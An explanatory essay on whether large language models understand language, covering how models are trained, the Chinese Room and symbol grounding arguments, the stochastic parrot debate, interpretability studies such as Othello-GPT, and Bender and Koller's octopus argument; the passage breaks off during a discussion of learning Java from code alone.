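# Do large language models understand language the way humans do?

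## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions, translate and summarise, usually in fluent prose, and they also write computer code. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about whether these models understand the words they handle.

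People were arguing about whether computers could understand language long before large language models existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer able to pass for a person in typed conversation should count as intelligent. By the late 1970s some researchers were claiming that their programs understood short English stories, and in 1980 the American philosopher John Searle challenged them with a thought experiment that people still argue over. The way machines learn has changed since then. A language model gets most of its language from an enormous quantity of text, whereas a child picks up language while looking around, grabbing things, asking questions and hearing corrections. Some researchers conclude that the model only fits statistical patterns and understands nothing. Others reply that text has enough structure, and enough connection with the world, for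 a model's words to mean something.

### How a language model is made

Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, shows how a common method splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer". The ordinary words stay whole, while the rarer name becomes "Lei" and "den". Cutting only at the spaces would produce an impractically large vocabulary that still lacked any word not seen in training, and cutting into single letters would turn every text into a very long sequence of tokens.

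The network then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training shifts these positions until tokens that occur in similar surroundings lie close together. The idea comes from linguistics. The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957), holds that the contexts in which a word occurs are a guide to its meaning. In Firth's words, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a program that only tracks neighbouring words can tell that the two are related without a definition of either. This is called distributional learning. The hypothesis can be read cautiously, as the claim that contexts reveal something about meaning, or more boldly, as the claim that the pattern of contexts is the meaning, which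 is far more contentious.

Older programs gave each word one fixed vector, which worked badly for words with several meanings, like "bank". Current models compute a new vector for each occurrence, so "bank" gets different vectors near "withdraw" and near "river". They do this through attention, which mixes information from the other tokens in a passage into each token's vector. Engineers call a network with this design a transformer.

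A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of". The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.45 for "tea", 0.30 for "coffee", 0.04 for "milk" and 0.00001 for "gravel", with the rest spread over the other tokens. The next word in the document is "coffee". The training program scores the prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. A perfect prediction would score zero. The program then slightly adjusts all the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have lowered the score. Given the same words again, the model might now give "coffee" a probability of 0.31, which scores 1.17, and the alternatives slightly lower probabilities.

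Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this step over a vast collection of text. GPT-3 and PaLM, two well-known models of the early 2020s, have more than 100 billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of words, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). To write something new, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most likely token gives predictable prose, while sampling more freely from the same model gives more variety and more oddities. The pretraining data of a text-only model contain no images, sound or action, so the network is never shown a cup.

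A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at being helpful, so developers train it further. They usually start with examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. For this step, they choose prompts that could draw a harmful or false answer, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with one true answer, and have the model produce several outputs for each. People rank the outputs by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A separate model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce outputs that the separate model scores highly. This later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a polite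 filter added to a neutral core.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human ranking with a test that a program or an environment can run, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in general is attractive because it is usually easier to recognise a good output than to create one, and because the learner generates its own training data by trying things. They call it the basis of modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before giving an answer.

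Most leading models also train on pictures. In one common method, the network learns to predict whether an image and a caption came as a pair, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog on a beach" get neighbouring vectors. Models trained on text together with images, sound, video or action are called multimodal, and some now control robots. In a 2026 post looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, readings of the robot's own posture and records of its movements.

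Lastly, a language model can use tools. Software around the model reads some of its output as commands, such as to search a database or run a program, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This can have a large effect. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to public genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

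The debate took shape around text-only models, so later changes in the models matter to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 paper was about systems that learned only from text. Their later post says models have since become more multimodal, more dependent on further training, and more often part of a larger system with tools. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They take images and documents as well as typed questions, search the web, run code, and work for long stretches with little supervision.

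Anyone who asks whether "the model" understands has to say what they mean by "the model". It could be the network straight after pretraining, the same network after further training on feedback and checkable tasks, or the whole product with its tools and stored notes. An argument that works against one of these may not apply to the others.

### Two thought experiments

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people would say no, though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained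 how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. When more Chinese comes in, he follows the rules and hands Chinese symbols back. The people outside call what they give him a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. His answers in the two languages look alike to the people outside, even though he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program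 cannot be enough for understanding, since he had done everything the computer does when it runs the program and still did not understand Chinese.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only a component and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Not everyone accepts that step. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a reversal of the story, published by the philosopher David Cole in 1984, in which each neuron in Cole's head is conscious and the neurons find it implausible that their joint activity could amount to someone who understands English. They would be wrong, so what a component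 can notice is a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

The Chinese Room makes it hard to infer understanding from good answers alone, since two ways of producing the same answers may differ in something that matters. It is weaker as a proof that no program could ever understand, because its key step relies on an intuition about the whole system that we form by imagining ourselves as one part of it, the person doing the clerical work. The encyclopedia also separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer cannot produce real understanding, from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems. Someone could accept the narrow conclusion without accepting the broader one.

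Ten years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a different thought experiment in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, so that looking up any string of symbols led you only to more symbols. Harnad thought this would be difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He thought learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would be impossible, and closer to the position of a computer that has only symbols.

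The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for people who read them, as with the words in a printed book. Harnad's proposed solution was to connect symbols to the senses. A person who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, and learns which features reliably separate a horse from a mule or a donkey. The name "horse" is then connected to this learned ability to pick out horses. Once some names are grounded this way, others can be learned from descriptions. Anyone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. Harnad saw neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features.

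Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room have different targets, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, although people often treat the dictionary as a restatement of the room and Harnad himself presented the room as an example of his problem. Searle asked about understanding. He aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, and wanted to cast doubt on strong AI in general. Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, whether or not the system that contains them understands anything. He aimed only at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem had a solution. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle leaves us to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that shuffles the symbols does not, while Harnad leaves us to explain how a system whose central part works on form alone could come to have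 meanings for its symbols.

Strictly, a language model is not a symbol system under Harnad's 1990 definition, which requires symbols with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for combining them. He held that neural networks fail to meet some of his criteria. A model's vectors are also not arbitrary, because their positions reflect how people use the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's worry still applies, because a text-only model relates vectors to other vectors much as a dictionary relates symbols to other symbols. They call this the vector grounding problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same worry in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate telegraph messages about things it has never encountered.

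### Meaning, reference, grounding and understanding

Four words are central to this debate, and writers switch between them. *Meaning* is the loosest. It can be what a speaker intends, what a word conventionally conveys, or the content of a thought. *Reference* is narrower. It is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. "Tony Blair" and "Britain's prime minister in 2004" refer to the same man but differ in meaning, and a person can understand the second phrase without knowing who that was.

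*Grounding* usually means a connection between words and something outside language. The term can also apply to representations, which are internal states of a person or a model that carry information about something and are used in later processing. Coelho Mollo and Millière found that researchers use the term in five ways, one of which involves nothing outside language.

| Sense of grounding | What it connects | Example |
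|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" picks out the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | a word and experiences of perceiving or acting | "football" goes with the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" goes with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | one speaker's use of a word and another's | one person says "the dog", the other asks "yours or mine?", and they settle on one animal |
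| Epistemic | a word and a store of recorded information | the 1970s program MYCIN checks a patient's symptoms against its medical rules |

Much confusion arises because "grounding" has several senses. A chatbot that looks up documents before answering has epistemic grounding, and its makers may fairly call it "grounded", but this doesn't address Harnad's problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that his problem concerns referential grounding. The other kinds connect one representation to another, such as a word to a remembered kick or to a database entry, without explaining how any of them comes to be about the world.

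*Understanding* is something a person or a system has, not a word. Searle declined to define it. When critics told him that it comes in degrees and kinds, he agreed but thought this didn't matter, because he needed only clear cases. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, which is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience.

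Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models have referentially grounded states, thanks to indirect links with the world and the right kind of training, but they say explicitly that this would not show that the models understand language. Nor would a failure of understanding prove that a model's words refer to nothing.

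### The argument, step by step

People often argue that language models don't understand language because they only predict words. The full argument, with the reasons people give for thinking that prediction falls short of understanding, is as follows.

1. People direct much of their own language learning. They choose what to attend to, what to try and what to ask.
2. People connect words with what they see, hear, feel and do.
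3. People find out whether what someone said, or what they themselves expected, is right. They do so by looking, by acting and from the way others respond.
4. Language models do none of this. They fit statistical patterns in text.
5. Understanding language as people do depends on learning and using it in these ways.
6. Therefore language models do not understand language as people do.

The first three claims are about people, and psychologists can test them. The claim about language models is also factual, but its truth depends on the model. It fits a text-only model fresh from pretraining quite well and a multimodal model less well. A model that has had thousands of its answers marked right or wrong by a program has had at least some kind of correction. The phrase "fit statistical patterns" describes what training rewards, but it doesn't specify what a network has to build internally to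 do well.

Premise 5 is the philosophical step, from how a learner acquired and used a language to what the learner now grasps. Someone could accept every fact in the list about children and machines and still reject this step. Having a body and a habit of asking questions may just be how humans happen to come to understand language.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that models do not understand *as people do*. Many who make it want to say that models do not understand *at all*. For that they need a stronger fifth premise, that nothing understands language in any way unless it learns and uses language as people do. Consider a scholar who has learned Sumerian from clay tablets. She has never heard it spoken, used it in daily life, or been corrected by a native speaker. Her grasp of the language surely differs from that of a child who grew up in Ur, yet nobody would say that she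 understands nothing. Her case shows that a different kind of understanding can still be understanding, so the claim that models do not understand at all needs a separate argument. It does not show that models understand, because she, like Harnad's decipherers, already had a first language and experience of the world when she came to the tablets.

Searle drew the strong conclusion that computer programs do not understand at all, arguing that he understands nothing in the room and neither does the machine. Lin rejects that conclusion and accepts only the modest one, that models do not understand as people do. On his account, current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains but lack the embodiment, continuing learning and stable inner state that human-like understanding would need. This disagreement is partly about words. If performance across tasks counts as a kind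 of understanding, models that perform well have that kind by definition, though Searle would answer that the man in the room also performs well without understanding. But the two conclusions also call for different evidence. Mistakes that no person would make give some support to the modest conclusion and very little to the strong one. Success on new and difficult tasks counts against the strong conclusion, at least for anyone who thinks that understanding shows in what one can do, but does not affect the modest one.

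## Is a language model only fitting statistical patterns?

Researchers can check the claim that models only fit statistical patterns more directly than any other step in the argument against understanding, because they can examine the computations inside a model.

### The stochastic parrot

The best-known version of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about the harms of building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from the web. But it also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

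Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms, such as sounds and spellings, with meanings, and that the training data contain only forms. When people talk, they intend to communicate something, and they keep track of what the listener already knows. A model does not communicate with anyone in this way during training, so on this view its text cannot express an intention or rest on any model of the world. Readers find meaning in it anyway because they are used to text written by people. Bender and colleagues were also not persuaded by high scores on tests of understanding, citing experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions and found that the models had been relying on them.

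In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull also objected that language models can describe and predict but not explain. Someone who sees an apple fall can describe what happened and predict that the next apple will fall too, but explaining it requires understanding why apples fall and what would happen if things were different. They held that the human mind builds explanations from small amounts of data, whereas a language model extracts correlations from vast amounts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has likewise dismissed deep learning as curve fitting, which he thinks cannot by itself yield causal knowledge.

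A language model could become an excellent predictor of text without grasping anything the text is about, and this is a serious objection to the claim that it understands language. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and correlations are often enough for a good prediction. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses from repeating cycles in their records without knowing what caused them. People would have trouble noticing that a model understood nothing, because they read meaning into anything fluent.

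People have since used the parrot phrase to make claims beyond this argument. Lin counts it among the slogans that began as limited points and turned into general theories of what language models are. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies at least seven claims people use it to make. Some are about how models work, such as the claim that they only store how often one word follows another. Others are about social standing, such as the claim that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says, and no discovery about how models work could refute those.

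According to the same essay, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, wrote in a 2026 post that AI systems, as distinct from language models, are not stochastic parrots. She also defended the phrase as a guard against humanising AI. The essay's author agrees that people humanise AI too readily, but doubts that the phrase originally had that purpose. Emily Bender has used the phrase in a much stronger sense. She told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*.

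### What "statistical" can mean

"Statistical" can describe how developers train a model, what they train it on, or how the trained model works. Developers do train models to match the statistics of text, at least in pretraining, though later training rewards other things. The data for a text-only model are also statistical, in that they record which words people put near which others. But "stitching together sequences" describes how the trained model produces its output, and we cannot determine that from the training objective and the data.

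Suppose a text reads "The box held three coins. Ann took one out and Ben put four in. The box now holds". The best next word is "six". One program could get this right because it has stored the whole passage along with the answer. Another could choose the word that most often followed "now holds" in its data, as older n-gram models did when they predicted each word from the few before it. A third could keep a running total of the coins. Developers might have trained all three on the same objective, and all three might succeed on this passage. On a new passage with different numbers, only the running total would help.

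In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Its replies could be as good as a person's, yet few people would call it intelligent. No real language model can work entirely by lookup, because the table would be too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store.

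A network too small to memorize its training text has to learn regularities that carry over to new text. These may be shallow, like the counts in an n-gram model, or the network may learn to compute the state of the thing described, if doing so lowers its prediction error. The training objective allows either, since a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms, as selection for reproduction produced eyes.

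### Reading a model's states, and changing them

A basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, is the probe, a small separate program trained to detect a fact from a network's internal numbers. To test whether a model represents that a box is empty, researchers run it on many passages, some with an empty box and some without, and save the vector x that one layer produces for each. Then they train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights w and a number b and computes w · x + b. A positive result means "empty" and a negative one means "not empty". Geometrically, training the probe means finding a flat surface that separates the empty-box vectors from the rest. If the probe also works on new passages, that layer carries the information.

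A probe can mislead because, if it is powerful enough, it might compute the answer itself from traces of the input. Researchers therefore run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the vector until the probe gives a different reading, let the network continue from there, and see whether the output changes to match. If switching the reading to "empty" makes the model continue the story as though the box were empty, the model is using that state to produce its text.

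### The Othello experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tools to the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

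The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, called Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its data contained only the names of squares, such as "E3" and "D6". The vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four central ones, which are occupied from the start. The researchers did not give the network a picture of the board, the rules, or the information that E3 is next to E4.

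After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Tested on games it had never seen, this copy made an illegal prediction 0.02 per cent of the time, so it cannot have been recalling whole games. Bender's remark about chance, which was about chatbots, does not fit this network.

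The researchers then used probes to predict from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A slightly more complicated probe, with one extra layer, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best point in the network. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information about the board had come from training.

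For the intervention, the researchers altered the network's vectors until the probe gave a different reading for one square. They had to repeat the change in each later layer because the network partly restored the original board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors on the altered boards. The network's new predictions therefore closely matched the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

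Only the more complicated probe could read the board, so the board may have been present in Othello-GPT only in the way that jet streams are present in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them. Someone who knows what to look for can find them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by using probes that looked for "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes then worked almost perfectly, and the researchers could control the network's moves by simple arithmetic on its vectors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral.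 All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

The Othello work refutes the claim that training on prediction can produce only surface statistics. It also undercuts the inference in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that a language model has no model of the world because its training data contains no shared thoughts. Othello-GPT's training data contained none either, yet the network developed a working model of the board. Going from this result to a chatbot that keeps track of what happens in a kitchen or a marriage is a big step, though, because Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and the researchers could generate as many perfect training examples as they wanted.

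### Good predictions from a bad law

A network can also predict very well without learning the principle behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test case from the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometrical patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws that also applied to much else. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting suns to predict where the planets would be next. It did this accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

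They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should predict this force well, since it depends on the same masses and distances that shape the orbit, but the network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit these predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts suited to particular tasks.

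They applied the same idea to Othello. Write φ(x) for the board that a sequence of moves x leads to. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled sequences, and record the label m(x) that it then predicts for other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two probabilities:

- respecting the state: P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′));
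- distinguishing states: P(m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

A network that generalises by board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different routes, and should not consistently give the same label to games that reach different positions. Both measures are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks had only a weak tendency to generalise by board position. They tended instead to group positions by which next moves were legal, so they could treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same moves.

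This result and the earlier ones can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that the network computes the state of the board and uses it to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues found that the network makes little use of the board when it has to learn something new. A person who knows Othello would use their knowledge of the board to answer any question about the game, so in this respect the network falls short of what most people would call knowing the position.

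The orbit result supports Chomsky's complaint that prediction is not explanation, at least for this network. The strongest evidence is that the network had no single law at all. Its lack of Newton's law matters less, since Kepler lacked it too and surely understood something about the planets. But Vafa and colleagues trained these transformers only on orbits or games, whereas a general language model is also trained on a great deal of physics text. General models have also become less brittle. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites their expert-level work in competition and research mathematics as evidence against the claim that their competence collapses on unfamiliar problems. A model that proves a conjecture nobody had proved before cannot have copied the proof from its training data, although it may still have combined many shortcuts.

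### Three kinds of understanding, with a mechanism for each

If some networks build internal structure and others rely on shortcuts, it helps to know which structures would count as understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

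Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found an example in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, where one direction, or feature, in the space of internal vectors became active for the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input named the bridge, described it, mentioned it in another language or showed a picture of it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks produced at most a weaker response. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of the usual reply that it was an AI and had no physical form. The feature therefore affected the model's output as well as responding to its input.

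State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and tracking facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which the network updates with every move.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a small transformer that researchers trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, much as hours go round a clock. There, 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network saw only some of the possible sums and was not given the rule. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump known as grokking. This occurred only when the training also penalised large weights, which works against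 storing every sum separately.

The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represented the angle by its sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network did with formulas familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Angles repeat after a full circle, so adding them makes the sum wrap round at 113. The network gave each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the scores of neighbouring answers are too close together. For 55 + 71, the correct answer is 13, but 12 and 14 still score 0.998. The network therefore combined the scores for five different values of k, so that a wrong answer that scored high for one value scored low for another. This method is very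 different from looking up sums in a table. The network was tiny and did nothing else, but researchers have found related methods in large language models doing ordinary addition.

### Many mechanisms at once

Large models usually use several mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one route through the network estimates the sum at around 92 while others compute its last digit, and together they give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route promotes sports in general because of words like "plays", and another promotes basketball because of the name. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another.

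Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. For example, a model is less likely to accept the valid argument "all apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" because its conclusion is implausible. People make similar mistakes, which psychologists call belief bias. But people can also notice that a shortcut has misled them and look for a principle that covers all the cases. Beckmann and Queloz think that models do not try to replace shortcuts with a general principle in this way.

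The different mechanisms can be partly separated. In one experiment, researchers removed the components of a model that matter only in particular cases and kept those that matter across many inputs. The model got worse at reciting its training data and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact. "Only fitting statistical patterns" is therefore a fair description of only part of what a model does. A correct answer does not show which mechanism produced it, and even broad success on a test could come from many shortcuts, so a high score alone is not enough reason to trust a model's answers.

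### What a sceptic can still say

Searle could have accepted all of this without changing his view. The man in his Chinese room could follow rules for keeping a grid of 64 squares and changing the marks on it whenever new symbols arrive. He would track an Othello game perfectly without knowing that there was a game. Beckmann and Queloz would say that the system registers the connections that matter, while Searle would say that nobody in the room grasps them. More probes cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about what the mechanism does.

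Bender's point about intention also still partly holds, because a network can represent a game board without intending to communicate anything. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether a system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, and that doesn't depend on the model's internal structure.

A sceptic can also ask why the numbers inside Othello-GPT should count as representing a board. The researchers knew to look for a board because they knew the data came from a board game, but the network received only 60 tokens and the order in which they occurred. Its internal states match the squares of a board, but they would match anything else with the same structure equally well.

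## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

In their 2020 paper *Climbing Towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Their argument rests on what the training data lack, so it would apply even to a perfect learner with unlimited text. Other researchers have since formulated parts of the dispute mathematically and published proofs supporting each side.

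### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, as the stochastic parrots paper later did. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a person can use e to convey, usually about the world outside language. Understanding means working out i from e. They also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays constant across an expression's uses. "The soup is hot" has the same conventional meaning whether the speaker is warning someone or calling people to eat.

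In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. Another day an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered a coconut, a stick or a bear, and could give only vague replies.

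Searle let the man in the Chinese Room give perfect answers and still denied that he understood. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a learner without meaning will eventually make mistakes that reveal the lack. Julian Michael (2020) points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* that their octopus only illustrates this claim and was not meant as a test of real models. But Bender and Koller did make a prediction about arithmetic. They reported that the 2019 model GPT-2 failed at simple problems, and expected the same of "any pure LM", a model trained only to predict text. The prediction soon proved wrong when the blogger Gwern Branwen gave their arithmetic questions to GPT-3, which answered them correctly. With some coaxing, GPT-3 also produced reasonable advice about bears, though Michael thought this showed little, since similar advice was almost certainly in its training data.

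### What the data lack and what a learner can infer

Bender and Koller argue that nothing could learn from text how expressions relate to the intents behind them, because text contains only the expressions. No one disputes that text lacks the intents, but the conclusion also assumes that a learner cannot infer from data what the data do not contain. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that assumption, because it inferred a board that its data never described.

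Statisticians routinely estimate unobserved quantities of this kind, which they call latent variables. Suppose a clerk sees only a shop's daily umbrella sales. She could work out that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and how likely one is to follow the other. Someone would only have to tell her which kind is wet. Michael makes this reply with a similar statistical model and adds a caution that also applies to the clerk. She does well partly because she assumed from the start that there were a few hidden kinds of day.

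Michael then gives the octopus a harder subject, colour. From listening to the cable, it knows where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. But it doesn't know what light, warm or saturated look like. It swims to the surface and asks A to show it the ends of each scale. Now it can pick out lavender, even though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael asks when the octopus learned the word, and the only answer he can accept is partly underwater and partly on land. Bender agreed, in the online discussion of her paper, that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and learn a great deal.

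The dispute is then over how much a learner needs besides text. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks that text may supply nearly everything. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, he argues that even reference is probably learnable from raw text, because some second-order patterns of co-occurrence, such as which words appear in similar contexts, are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and images. If words and images are arranged in similar ways, a learner might match them with few or no labelled examples. Whether this matching would amount to reference is a separate question.

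Other replies address how meaning gets into the patterns. The linguist Christopher Potts and Michael both argued in 2020 that people write to tell each other things, so their choice of which sentences to put together leaves traces of meaning. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who says "I have two cats". That person is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but could continue with "One is orange". A model that predicts well which sentences follow which may therefore need to represent which sentences contradict or follow logically from others. Potts has since become more confident. He says in Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* that there is a lot of evidence that models are learning a mapping from linguistic forms to human concepts, which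 suggests to him that they are "on the road to true understanding".

If the claim is only about definitions, none of these replies counts against it. If meaning is a relation to intents about the world, a learner that has had no contact with the world lacks that relation, no matter what it can do. But Bender and Koller also said that such a learner could not *behave* as though it had the relation, and the proofs address that claim.

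### Learning Java without running it

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without sample inputs and outputs or a compiler, the program that turns Java into something a computer can run. Somebody then gives the model a program and asks what the program would output. Bender and Koller thought the model plainly couldn't answer, because the code does not include instructions for executing it.

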